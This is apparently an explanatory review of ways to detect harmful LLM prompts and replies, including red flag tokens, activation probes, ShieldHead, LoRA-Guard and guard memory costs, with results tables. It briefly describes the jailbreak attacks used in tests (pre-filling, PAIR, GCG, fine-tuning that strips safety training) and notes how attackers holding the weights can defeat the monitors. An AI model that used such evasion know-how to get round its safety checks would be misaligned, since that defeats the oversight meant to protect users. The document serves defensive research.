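| "shop" | 4 | 26.9% | 4 | 24.5% |
| Red flag | −2 | 0.07% | 3 | 9.0% |

The bias multiplies the odds of the red flag token by e⁵, or about 148. The other two tokens lose some probability, but "zoo" remains 2.7 times as likely as "shop".

A bias toward the red flag token makes the model write it more often without making the model a better classifier. A threshold of 0.001 without the bias flags the same positions as a threshold of about 0.13 with it. The bias also raises the token's probability in harmless replies. If the token has a probability of 0.00001 at every step of a harmless 400-token reply, the software would pick it at some point in 0.4% of such replies without the bias and in 45% with it.

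Long harmless replies are more likely than short ones to trigger the check by mistake, because one high reading anywhere is enough. An operator therefore needs to set the threshold using harmless replies about as long as those in real traffic.

### What the tests found

The researchers trained three open models from 2024, each with roughly 3 to 7 billion parameters: Llama 3.2 3B, Phi-3.5 and a Mistral model. Each training run used a single A100 GPU.

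They then attacked the models with the 159 harmful prompts in HarmBench's standard test set. They counted a defence as successful if the model refused, as judged by GPT-4o, or if the red flag token's probability passed the threshold. The results therefore measure refusals and warnings together. There were four kinds of attack:

- Pre-filling makes the reply begin with words of agreement.
- Sampling repeats the request, in this case up to 16 times.
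- PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request.
- GCG is an automated search that uses the target model's weights.

The tests compared the red flag method with the original models, a form of adversarial training called CAT, and a version of the method that puts the token only at the start of the reply. CAT trains a model to refuse while an automated attack disturbs its inputs.

The red flag models stopped nearly all pre-filling and sampling attacks and did very well against PAIR. Their largest advantage over CAT came with pre-filling on Llama 3.2, where CAT failed to refuse most of the harmful requests once the reply had begun with agreement. A red flag can still work there because it doesn't require the model to switch from agreeing to refusing. The test slightly favours the method, since the check could also use the probabilities at the positions the attacker had filled in.

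The red flag models resisted the GCG attack only somewhat better than the original models. Xhonneux and colleagues conclude that an attacker with access to the weights can break the link between harmful text and the red flag token.

The red flag models scored about as well as the originals on MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions. On 159 harmless prompts, CAT's score fell by 4%, a sign that it refused too much. But 159 prompts are too few to establish a low false positive rate. Even if a check raised no false alarms on them, its underlying false positive rate could be as high as 2.3% (the upper limit of the exact 95% confidence interval). In the earlier example of a million requests, that would mean about 23,000 false alarms a day.

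The version with the token fixed at the start was only slightly worse than the full method against most attacks, though the gap was larger against GCG. At that point the model has processed little besides the prompt, so for openly harmful requests like those in HarmBench, most of the evidence seems to be available before the model writes anything. These results only weakly support the idea that monitoring the whole reply matters. A better test would use prompts that look innocent but lead to harmful replies.

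#### Long conversations

All the training examples had one user message and one reply, so the model might have learned to raise a warning only near the start of a conversation. To check this, the researchers took 50 harmless chats of different lengths from the UltraChat dataset and added harmful requests at the end. The warning token's probability stayed low during the model's harmless replies and rose sharply when harmful text appeared. This rise didn't weaken as the conversations grew to nearly 2,000 tokens. Many conversations today are much longer, and the experiment didn't cover harm that builds gradually over several messages.

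#### An adapter that survives fine-tuning

Some providers let customers fine-tune a model through an API, which customers can use to remove its safety training. Xhonneux and colleagues simulated such an attack on Llama 3.2 with about 100 harmful examples. After the attack, they added a separate LoRA adapter that they had trained on the original model to hold the red flag behaviour.

The adapter still detected harmful replies well, while the fixed-position version did poorly. This is better evidence than the main experiment that the adapter can flag harm at any point in a reply. An adapter containing CAT also helped, but CAT has no threshold for the operator to adjust. Combining the two adapters worked better than using either alone, although catching more harmful replies still meant more false alarms.

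The red flag adapter did little damage to legitimate fine-tuning. Llama 3.2 scored 24.1% on GSM8K before fine-tuning on school mathematics and 61.0% afterwards. The fine-tuned model scored 62.2% with the adapter added and 59.4% with the adapter applied twice.

### Other tokens and other positions

The fixed-position comparison is adapted from *Refusal Tokens* (2024), which trains a model to begin each reply with either a "refuse" token or a "respond" token. An operator can adjust the probability of the "refuse" token to make the model more or less cautious without retraining it. *Refusal Tokens* also tests five tokens for different reasons to refuse, which lets an operator adjust each category independently.

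A refusal token predicts whether the model is about to respond or refuse, while a red flag token indicates whether the text is harmful. If a jailbreak gets the model to comply, a "respond" token would correctly predict its behaviour but be useless as a warning. The prediction can also be wrong, because the model sometimes writes one token and then does the opposite. And because the refusal token is fixed at the start, it can't reflect anything the model writes later.

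*STShield* (2025) has the main model add one token, "safe" or "harm", after it finishes its reply. The token can reflect the whole reply and takes only one extra decoding step, but the operator has to hold the text back until the verdict arrives.

Other methods have the model repair its reply. In *Backtracking for Safety* (2025), special tokens mark the start and end of a harmful passage so that the model can replace it. The paper also proposes separate tokens for different policies, such as those on racism and sexism, each with its own adjustable bias. Its training method teaches the model to produce the correction without teaching it to write the harmful passage. A 2024 method trained models to emit a reset token and then refuse, but Xhonneux and colleagues warn that its training objective could make harmful text before the reset more likely. Repair keeps the harmless parts of an answer,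 which a block would discard, but in a streamed reply the user may see the harmful passage before the model replaces it.

*Self-ReSET* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that write out their reasoning before they answer, training them to recover when that reasoning becomes unsafe. In one published example, the trained model abandons an unsafe line of reasoning and politely refuses. In another, it never begins one, while the original model complies from the first token. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the training works. The method is meant to make the model behave better, but it doesn't give the operator a score to monitor.

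Diffusion language models need a different kind of signal, because they start with masked positions and can fill them in any order. *A2D* (2025) trains such a model to predict the ordinary end-of-text token wherever a masked passage would be harmful. That token's probability then serves as a warning at every step. If it exceeds a threshold at the first step, the software can stop before the model produces any text.

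A model can also check its partial reply without a special token. In *Think Twice, Generate Once* (2025), the software interrupts the model during decoding and asks it whether the text so far is harmful, which is the same direct question used in a second call. The software then compares the probabilities of the words "harmless" and "harmful". If the verdict is "harmless", the model continues. Otherwise, it goes back and rewrites that part.

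*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) uses two versions of the same model. The original writes the reply, and a version with extra safety training scores the partial text at a random 20% of the decoding steps. One bad score stops the reply. In the paper's tests, this worked much better than a single check at the end, even though the final check could see more text. This may be because a harmful passage stands out most just after the model has written it, and later text can dilute it. Repeated checks also have more chances to catch harm and to raise false alarms.

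### What the provider has to control

A red flag token works only if the provider can read the model's probabilities and stop the text before it reaches the user. The provider can do this when people use the model through a website or an API, but not once the weights are public, because anyone who runs the model on their own computer can ignore the token or remove the adapter. The same applies to any other warning that the provider's software must act on. A repair or refusal trained into the model doesn't need that software, but further fine-tuning can remove it.

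The provider must also train the main model, or at least an adapter for it. Xhonneux and colleagues acknowledge that their method has many settings to tune and that what it flags as harmful depends on its training examples. Probes, such as those in *PGuard*, can also score each token without changing the main model's weights.

A separate streaming guard works without retraining the main model or accessing its internals. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one that receives the user's prompt at the same time as the main model, then each token of the reply as the main model writes it. The guard labels each token safe, unsafe or potentially controversial. The operator still has to control the output to act on those labels, and must also run a second model throughout the reply.

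## Can a safety verdict be read from work the model has already done?

A probe is a very small classifier that scores safety from activations the main model computes anyway. It can use only information that the main model already represents and that such a small classifier can extract. Developers can often get a more accurate check by retraining a small part of the model for this task, though this takes somewhat more computation.

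### How a linear probe works

The simplest probe takes the activations from one layer at one token, multiplies each number by a learned weight, and adds up the results. A sigmoid function (σ) then converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

Here *h* is the vector of activations, *w* is the list of weights, and *b* is a constant that shifts all scores up or down.

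Suppose a model had only two activations per token, and training produced *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −1:

| Token taken from | Activations | 2*h*₁ − *h*₂ − 1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request for help poisoning someone | (2, 0.5) | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| A question about storing pesticides safely | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.50 |
| A request for a cake recipe | (0.5, 1) | −1 | 0.27 |

The points where 2*h*₁ − *h*₂ = 1 get a score of exactly 0.5 and form a straight line. The probe classifies tokens on one side as harmful and tokens on the other as harmless. Llama 3 8B has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, so a probe on one layer has 4,096 weights, and the line becomes a flat boundary in 4,096 dimensions.

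To train the probe, developers run labelled examples through the main model, save the activations, and use logistic regression to find the probe weights that best reproduce the labels. The main model's own weights do not change.

A probe's weights may pick up harm itself, alarming words, or the refusal that the model is about to write, depending on the training examples. A probe can therefore do very well on familiar data and much worse on new data. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B with prompts from 29 public datasets. A linear probe's AUROC was 0.998 on unseen prompts from the same datasets. When they left a whole dataset out of training and tested on it, the average AUROC fell to between 0.81 and 0.92 across five probe designs.

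### Combining the readings from many tokens

A prompt has many tokens, but the operator needs one verdict, and training labels usually apply to whole prompts. A probe therefore needs a rule for combining, or pooling, what it reads at different tokens. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested three approaches on Anthropic's models: a mean, an exponential moving average and a suffix question.

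A mean probe averages the activations of all the tokens and scores the average. Training takes little compute because each prompt contributes a single vector. In a long prompt, however, a harmful passage may make up only a tiny part of the average.

An exponential moving average (EMA) probe uses the weights of the mean probe but scores each token separately. It keeps a running average in which recent tokens count most:

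average at token *t* = 0.5 × score at token *t* + 0.5 × average at token *t* − 1.

The prompt's final score is the highest value that the running average reaches.

Suppose a prompt of 1,000 tokens contains a harmful passage of five tokens. Each of the five scores 0.90, and every other token scores 0.05. A mean probe gives the whole prompt a score of 0.051, compared with 0.050 for a prompt of the same length without the passage. No practical threshold could separate the two. The running average behaves very differently:

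| Position | Token score | Running average |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the passage | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Harmful token 1 | 0.90 | 0.475 |
| Harmful token 2 | 0.90 | 0.688 |
| Harmful token 3 | 0.90 | 0.794 |
| Harmful token 4 | 0.90 | 0.847 |
| Harmful token 5 | 0.90 | 0.873 |
| First token after the passage | 0.05 | 0.462 |

With a threshold of 0.7, the EMA probe flags the prompt at the third harmful token. The averaging also gives some protection against stray readings, since a single token scoring 0.95 would raise the average only to 0.5. But long harmless texts are more likely than short ones to cause false alarms, as with red flag tokens.

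Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both problems in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training data contained no very long prompts, except in one comparison. The long test prompts were mostly code, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

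| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| EMA | 1.7% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 3.3% |
| Attention within a sliding window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 11.5% |

The mean probe missed nearly every long attack. The EMA probe caught almost all of them but also flagged three quarters of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The three-quarters figure is imprecise because the set seems to contain only 61 conversations, judging by the percentages in the last column. The researchers chose each probe's threshold using only short prompts. A higher threshold would reduce the EMA probe's false alarms on long prompts but let more attacks through.

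The other probes in the table learn which tokens to focus on. An attention probe gives each token a weight that depends on its activations, then takes the weighted average of the token scores. It missed only 10% of short attacks. But the weights add up to 1, so the harmless tokens in a very long prompt can still outweigh a brief harmful passage. MultiMax avoids this by keeping only the highest-scoring token for each of several learned patterns.

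The sliding-window version is a compromise that calculates an attention-weighted average within every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) had used a simpler form with ordinary averages. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Kramár and colleagues chose the sliding-window probe for their further experiments, and their findings informed the probes Google runs in Gemini.

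Anthropic has also moved to a window. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a production-grade system in which the probe averages its readings over several consecutive tokens, so that one odd activation can't flag a whole exchange.

### Reading the activations after a question

With a suffix probe, the software adds a question to the end of the prompt and reads the activations at the question's last token. Because that token comes last, its vector can contain information from the entire prompt, so the probe doesn't need to pool activations across tokens. Anthropic's suffix is a question about whether the conversation contains information that enables biological harm. It ends with the words "The dialog was", so the model's next word would be its verdict.

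The suffix probe applies its own trained weights to the activations from which the main model would produce its answer to the suffix's question. A second call to the main model might use the same question, but it would take the model's answer as the verdict. The software can process the suffix using the KV cache from the prompt, read the score, and discard the suffix's part of the cache, so the main model writes the same reply it would have written without the check.

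The question does not need much content. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) compared several suffixes on three open models. They tested each probe on a dataset left out of its training. The table shows the change in AUROC, in percentage points, compared with a probe that reads the prompt without a suffix. Each figure is an average over nine datasets that contain malicious prompts.

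| Suffix | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| An instruction to read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| An instruction to classify the input as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| An instruction to classify it as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

The A/B suffix helped about as much as naming the real classes, even though it doesn't explain what the two letters mean. The probe already learns the difference between malicious and benign prompts from its training labels. The instruction to classify seems to help by making the model represent different kinds of malicious prompt more similarly, which David and Fomin observed most clearly in Gemma. At a fixed false positive rate of 1%, however, naming the real classes helped Llama and Gemma more than the A/B suffix did. Qwen gained little from any suffix, perhaps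 because its probe already had an AUROC of about 95% without one.

A suffix also makes a probe less sensitive to typing mistakes. In *Latent Undertow*, David and colleagues found that one typo rotates the activation vector at that token by 43° to 56° on average. The effect falls below 15% of its original size within about ten tokens, so a probe that reads only the end of the user's message is vulnerable to mistakes near the end. After an average of 3.3 small edits per message, such as a wrong letter or a changed punctuation mark, its detection rate at a 1% false positive rate dropped from 97.4% to 85.4%. When the probe instead read the end of a short suffix, the loss shrank from 12 points to 0.6.

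Pooling protects against these mistakes too. A probe that averaged the last 16 tokens lost only 0.9 points, but it lost 4.5 when the researchers put a typo in every second word, because then no part of the message was free of errors. Even the attention and maximum-based probes lost about 3.8 points in that test.

### Sharing most of the main model

A probe has few weights with which to interpret the activations. Developers can add more capacity and still share most of the main model, and there are three well-documented ways of doing so:

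| Design | New trained parts | What stays unchanged in the main model | What the check has to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One retrained layer | A second version of the last layer | All original layers, including the last | The new layer, plus a question after the prompt |
| ShieldHead | A small network after the last layer | All weights and the reply | The small network |
| LoRA-Guard | An adapter and an output layer | All original weights, and every reply written with the adapter off | A full reading of the text with the adapter on |

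Developers could also train the main model to classify text, but this might make its answers worse, and they would have to repeat part of its training whenever they wanted to correct the classifier. Keeping the new parts separate avoids both problems.

### One retrained layer

In the design that Cunningham and colleagues tested at Anthropic, the classifier branches off from the main model just before the last layer. Activations pass through the original last layer to produce the reply, and through a retrained version of that layer to complete the suffix with "harmful" or "not". Because the two versions are separate, the retraining can't affect the reply.

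Using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a safety filter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the computation needed to serve Sonnet. The researchers wanted to know how much of that extra computation they could save by reusing Sonnet's activations.

All the classifiers in the study used models from the Claude 3 Sonnet family. The largest was the main model, and four smaller ones served as dedicated classifiers, using about 25%, 9%, 2% and 0.6% as much computation as the main model. The researchers trained every classifier on the same roughly 70,000 prompts. Half were attempts to obtain information about making biological weapons, and half were harmless. Claude 3.5 models wrote all the prompts, following a document that set out what the classifier should permit and forbid. Other software then disguised some of the prompts, for example by translating them.

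The harmful prompts in the test set came from two sources. About 4,000 were dangerous biology questions in various disguises, some of which didn't appear in the training data. Another 2,500 came from people Anthropic had invited to attack an earlier set of classifiers, and a separate classifier had judged the main model's reply to each of these to be harmful. The harmless prompts included many requests that only sound dangerous.

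The researchers compared the classifiers using a version of AUROC that covers only false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale. The ranges from 0.1% to 1% and from 1% to 10% therefore count equally. In ordinary AUROC, rates between 0.1% and 1% take up less than 1% of the horizontal axis.

| Classifier | Assumed cost, as a share of the main model's | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probe | 0.1% | Below the dedicated classifier that costs 0.6% |
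| EMA probe | 0.1% | Between the dedicated classifiers that cost 2% and 9% |
| Suffix probe | 3% | Similar to the EMA probe |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About equal to the dedicated classifier that costs 25% |

The retrained layer performed almost as well as a classifier made by retraining the entire main model. Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear improvement, so the activations before the last layer seem to contain most of what the classifier needs. On unseen prompts of the same kind as its training data, the retrained layer did much worse than dedicated classifiers with similar test scores. Its advantage appeared only on the test set, which contained unfamiliar disguises and attacks. The researchers think the larger model's activations help the classifier generalise.

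The computation figures in the table are rough values, which the researchers published in place of real ones because Anthropic keeps the architecture of its models confidential. A probe or a single layer clearly needs far less computation than a dedicated model, but the ratios are only approximate. The comparison may also overstate the advantage of methods that reuse activations, because longer training could have improved the small dedicated models.

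The detectors judged only prompts, so the study doesn't measure how well they would detect harm in a reply. The people who wrote the 2,500 attack prompts were trying to defeat other classifiers, which protected Claude 3.5 models, and had no access to the probes or the retrained layer. An attacker who targeted these detectors might find them easier to defeat than a separate model, because they depend on the activations of the model under attack. The researchers recommend testing the detectors against such attacks before any developer relies on the results. They also tried the detectors as the first stage of a cascade, where the EMA probe and the retrained layer worked best.

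### ShieldHead

*ShieldHead* (Xuan, Mao and colleagues, 2025) checks replies as the main model writes them. It adds a small neural network beside the model's output layer, or head, which computes the logits from the model's final activations. This second head converts the same activations into probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe", so every new token comes with a verdict on the text so far. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the second head adds 0.4 milliseconds to the 48 milliseconds that each token takes.

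The difficulty is in the training labels. Public datasets label whole prompts and replies, but most words in a harmful reply are harmless by themselves. If every token in a harmful reply counts as unsafe, the head learns from a lot of wrong labels. Xuan and colleagues correct the labels gradually during training:

1. Each token starts with the label of the prompt or reply it belongs to.
2. For each class, the software keeps a prototype, which is a running average of the activations of the tokens that the head assigns to that class most confidently.
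3. The software compares each token's activations with both prototypes and calculates how likely the token is to belong to each class.
4. It moves the token's label part of the way towards that result.

The last step uses the formula

new label = *s* × old label + (1 − *s*) × prototype result,

where *s* falls from 0.98 to 0.5 as training progresses. Suppose the word "the" appears in a harmful reply, so its label starts at 1 (unsafe), but its activations give it only a 0.2 probability of being unsafe. With *s* at 0.98, its label drops to 0.984. With *s* at 0.5, it would drop to 0.6. The labels change slowly at first because the prototypes are unreliable early on. The head also learns from the original labels, which it has to predict at the last token of the prompt and the last token of the reply.

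Without the corrections, average F1 was about 2 points lower for both prompts and replies, and training on the uncorrected token labels was slightly worse than using no token labels.

Xuan and colleagues trained ShieldHead on about 38,000 pairs of prompts and replies from the public dataset behind WildGuard, a separate guard model. ShieldHead's average F1 was 79.3% on three sets of prompts and 84.3% on two sets of replies, compared with 77.1% and 82.9% for a version of WildGuard built on the same base model, Gemma 2 9B. At least on these tests, a small head on a general-purpose model can match a guard whose developers retrained all its weights. Llama Guard 3, which had different training data, scored 74.1% and 81.5%.

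ShieldHead's advantage on replies comes entirely from one dataset, Safe-RLHF, where it scored 88.5% and WildGuard scored 83.8%. On the other dataset, BeaverTails, WildGuard was 2 points ahead. ShieldHead's score on Safe-RLHF fell to 76.7% when it used Llama 3.1 8B as the base model. With Gemma 2, the average scores for the 2 billion and 27 billion parameter versions were within about a point of each other, so the choice of base model can make more difference than its size.

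With Llama 3.1 8B, a five-layer head also scored about 5 points higher than a single-layer one, but further layers brought no clear benefit. A linear probe seems likely to miss some of the useful information, at least in the final activations.

There is less evidence that ShieldHead can locate the point where a reply turns harmful. To test this, two people labelled every token in 30 pairs of prompts and replies, and ShieldHead reached an F1 of 84.7% and an accuracy of 78.0%. But 1,745 of the 2,694 tokens were unsafe, partly because the labelling rules counted every token after the first unsafe one as unsafe. A classifier that called every token unsafe would have had an F1 of 78.6% and an accuracy of 64.8%.

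### LoRA-Guard

A head can only interpret the activations it receives, while an adapter changes how the model computes them. *LoRA-Guard* (Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety classifier that uses an adapter, developed at Samsung for phones and other devices with too little memory for a second language model. To judge a text, the software switches on a LoRA adapter and sends the final activations to a guard head. It switches the adapter off and uses the ordinary head to answer the user.

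LoRA saves parameters by restricting the form of the changes. If *W* is one of the model's weight matrices, the adapter replaces it with

*W* + (*α* / *r*) × *A* × *B*,

where *A* is a tall, narrow matrix with *r* columns and *B* is a short, wide one with *r* rows. The number *r* is the rank, and *α* controls the strength of the change.

In Llama 2 7B, the matrices that LoRA-Guard adapts have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights each. With a rank of 8, *A* and *B* together have 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 weights for each adapted matrix. The adapter changes two matrices in each of the model's 32 layers, which takes 4.19 million weights, and the guard head adds another 4,096. The total is about 4.2 million, which matches the paper's figure. The original Llama Guard adds 6.74 billion weights, about 1,600 times as many. Some other adapters in the paper are larger, so Elesedy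 and colleagues put the reduction at 100 to 1,000 times.

The first set of adapters was trained on 4,096 examples from ToxicChat, a dataset of real conversations with a public chatbot. A head was also trained without an adapter. The results are areas under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores roughly the share of harmful items in the data.

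| Chat model | Linear head only | Small network as head | Adapter and linear head |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The adapter made a large difference, especially for the smallest model. The number of extra parameters doesn't explain this, because on Llama 3 8B the adapter has 3.4 million parameters and the small network has 5.1 million. The parameters were more useful inside the model than on top of it. ShieldHead got good results without an adapter, but it had about nine times as many training examples, as well as the corrected token labels.

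Even the linear head did better than asking the model directly. When the researchers asked Llama 2 and Llama 3 whether the ToxicChat conversations were harmful, both had an F1 of 0.44. Their linear heads reached about 0.70, and the versions with adapters reached 0.81 and 0.83. The test used older models and one simple prompt, so the gap could be smaller today.

The released version of Llama Guard had an AUPRC of 0.63 on ToxicChat, which rose to 0.81 after its developers fine-tuned it on that dataset. These results aren't exactly comparable with LoRA-Guard's, because they appear to be for prompts alone, while LoRA-Guard also received the replies.

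On a second dataset, from OpenAI, LoRA-Guard and Llama Guard both had AUPRCs of 0.82 to 0.83. But this test barely separates good classifiers from bad ones. The researchers counted a text as harmful if any of its eight labels was missing, which seems to have put about three quarters of the texts in the harmful class, so random guessing would score around 0.75. At the default threshold, the main LoRA-Guard versions caught only 34% to 44% of the harmful texts, while Llama Guard caught 73%.

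The same problem affects the test of LoRA-Guard on unfamiliar data. Adapters trained on ToxicChat seemed to perform almost as well on the OpenAI dataset, but there was little performance to lose. When adapters were trained on the OpenAI dataset and tested on ToxicChat, the AUPRC for Llama 3 8B fell from 0.90 to 0.39 and varied widely between training runs. Elesedy and colleagues warn against using LoRA-Guard on a new kind of text without further training.

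#### An adapter that can reuse the cache

LoRA-Guard shares the main model's weights, but turning on its adapter changes them, so the software can't reuse the KV cache the model has already computed and the model has to read the entire text again.

*Activated LoRA* (Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues, 2025), from IBM, removed this limitation. Its adapter changes the model's weights only for tokens from a short activation sequence onwards. Everything before that point is identical to what the main model computed, so the software can reuse the cache. If the adapter checks a prompt first, the main model can likewise use the resulting cache to write its answer.

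The adapter can no longer change how the model processes the conversation, only how it uses the result, which could make the verdict less accurate. In a test with 3,282 jailbreaks and harmless prompts from datasets not used in training, the difference was small. The activated adapter caught 86.3% of the jailbreaks with a false positive rate of 1.3%, while an ordinary LoRA adapter caught 89.8% with a false positive rate of 1.1%. Both were trained mainly on prompts that use social manipulation, such as persuasion, so the results may not hold for other kinds of attack.

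## How much memory does each arrangement need?

A running language model needs GPU memory for its weights and its KV cache. Each running copy of the model needs one set of weights, which takes the same space however many people use that copy. The cache grows with the number and length of the conversations in progress. A separate guard model adds both weights and cache. Self-checks add few weights or none, but some need a lot of extra cache.

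### The arithmetic

Models usually store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes. A main model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 GB, and one with 70 billion takes 140 GB. Adding an 8-billion-parameter guard takes another 16 GB, which doubles the memory needed for weights with the smaller main model but increases it by only 11% with the larger one.

The size of the cache depends on the model's layout. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, and each layer stores one key and one value per token. Each key or value contains 1,024 numbers of two bytes:

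32 layers × 2 vectors × 1,024 numbers × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB per token.

A conversation of 4,096 tokens takes about 0.54 GB. The 70-billion-parameter version has 80 layers, so it needs 320 KiB per token and 1.34 GB for the same conversation.

The main model needs that cache to write its answer, with or without a check. The table shows what each check adds for a conversation of 4,096 tokens:

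| Check | Extra weights, 8B main model | Extra weights, 70B main model | Extra cache, 8B | Extra cache, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate 8B guard | 16 GB | 16 GB | 0.54 GB | 0.54 GB |
| Second call that repeats the text in a new prompt | None | None | 0.54 GB | 1.34 GB |
| Second call that adds a 50-token question to the conversation | None | None | 7 MB | 16 MB |
| Adapter like LoRA-Guard's | 7 MB | 33 MB | 0.54 GB | 1.34 GB |
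| Linear probe on one layer | 8 KB | 16 KB | None | None |

The software can free the extra cache as soon as the check ends, but the extra weights stay in memory.

The adapter's cache for rereading the conversation takes far more memory than its weights, but an activated LoRA avoids most of this memory use. A second version of the last layer, as in Anthropic's experiment, would take about 0.44 GB on the smaller model and 1.7 GB on the larger. Probes stay small even when they are more elaborate than a weighted sum. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained a six-layer probe with 12.6 million parameters for Llama 3.1 8B, which would take about 25 MB at 16 bits per parameter.

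A self-check can need more memory than a guard. On the 70-billion-parameter model, each second call that repeats the text takes 0.8 GB more cache than the guard would. If more than about 20 of these checks run at once, the extra cache exceeds the 16 GB that the guard's weights occupy. An operator with a large main model and heavy traffic therefore saves memory only if the self-check reuses the existing cache.

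### What SelfGrader's tests measured

Zhang and colleagues measured how much GPU memory SelfGrader and the original Llama Guard added when protecting Llama 3 8B:

| Test | SelfGrader | Llama Guard | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common jailbreaks (main experiment) | 640 MB | 22,214 MB | 35 |
| Attacks that adapt to the model's replies | 480 MB | 13,911 MB | 29 |
| Prompt injection | 329 MB | 13,572 MB | 41 |

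The figure of 22,214 MB is surprisingly high, since the original Llama Guard's 6.74 billion weights take 13.5 GB at 16 bits, close to the other two measurements. Llama Guard, Perplexity Filter, SelfDefend and WildGuard all took 8,300 to 8,800 MB more in the main experiment than in the same test with Qwen2.5 7B as the main model. The excess therefore probably comes from how the main experiment ran, although the paper doesn't explain it. Llama Guard should need about 13.5 GB, plus its cache.

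Running SelfGrader's grading method on a separate model gives a cleaner comparison. With ten possible grades, the method took 640 MB when Llama 3 graded its own prompts, and 14,283 or 15,695 MB when one of two separate safety models graded them. Loading the second model accounts for nearly all of the difference.

The paper doesn't break down the 640 MB, but most of it is probably KV cache. SelfGrader adds no weights, but its grading instruction comes before the user's prompt, so it has to build a new cache. The number of possible grades hardly matters, since going from 101 to 1,000 added only 20 MB. SelfGrader's memory use also rises with the amount of cache each main model needs per token, calculated here from the models' layouts:

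| Main model | Cache per token | Memory added by SelfGrader |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56 KiB | 374 MB |
| Llama 3 8B | 128 KiB | 640 MB |
| Vicuna 13B | 800 KiB | 2,766 MB |

All three measurements are close to the memory needed for a 3,200-token cache plus a fixed 200 MB. A 3,200-token input is a plausible length for the grading instruction, its sample questions and a long jailbreak prompt combined. The fixed 200 MB could be temporary activations and logits. Three measurements are too few to establish this breakdown, but they suggest that longer prompts or more simultaneous checks would raise the 640 MB figure.

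A method that uses the main model's own computation can still need a lot of memory. GradSafe, which Wang and colleagues class among the methods that work inside the main model, looks for jailbreaks in the model's gradients. A gradient has one number for each weight it covers, showing how a small change in that weight would affect the result. GradSafe added 50,587 MB of memory in SelfGrader's main experiment, more than twice as much as Llama Guard.

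### Smaller guards

Khatri and colleagues list the need for dedicated GPUs among the drawbacks of separate guards. That is a fair objection to a guard with 8 billion parameters, but many guards are much smaller. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), a comparison of defences against harmful prompts, reports sizes from 91 MB to 26 GB. Its classifiers based on BERT, DeBERTa and GPT-2, which are small language models from before 2022, take between 371 and 548 MB.

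*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports 1.01 to 3.06 GB of GPU memory for its own three guards and 1.04 to 1.90 GB for Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2. It also lists up to 78 GB for GuardReasoner, a guard that writes out its reasoning, although Zhang and colleagues measured about 15 GB. The higher figure may be because serving software often reserves most of a GPU's memory in advance. Published memory measurements from different setups are therefore hard to compare.

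A guard can also run without a GPU. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers that run on an ordinary processor and judge a prompt by how often certain words or strings of letters occur in it. The best of them matched a 2-billion-parameter guard on familiar kinds of jailbreak. But on prompts from sources left out of training, every classifier had an F1 below 0.43, and they confidently labelled 72% of the attacks as harmless.

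#### How Meta compressed a guard to 440 MB

To make Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4, the version for phones, Fedorov and colleagues started from Llama 3.2 1B and reduced its size in four steps:

| Step | Size afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting model at 16 bits | 2.8 GB |
| Remove 4 of the 16 layers and narrow the rest | 2.1 GB |
| Store the weights of the linear layers in 4 bits | 0.9 GB |
| Store the input embeddings in 4 bits | 0.5 GB |
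| Keep only 20 tokens in the output layer | 0.4 GB |

The researchers removed the layers that changed their input least. They also quantised the weights, which means storing them in fewer bits. Each group of 256 weights shares a scale, *s*, equal to the largest absolute weight in the group divided by 7.5. The software divides each weight by *s* and rounds to a whole number from −8 to 7, which fits in 4 bits. For example, if the largest absolute weight is 0.15, *s* is 0.02. A weight of 0.033 becomes 1.65, which rounds to 2, so the model later uses 0.04 instead. The researchers simulated this rounding during training so that the model could adjust to the errors.

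The last step, dropping the output tokens that the guard never uses, works only because a guard needs so few different tokens for its answers. It cut the output layer from 262.6 million weights to about 41,000 and saved 131 MB.

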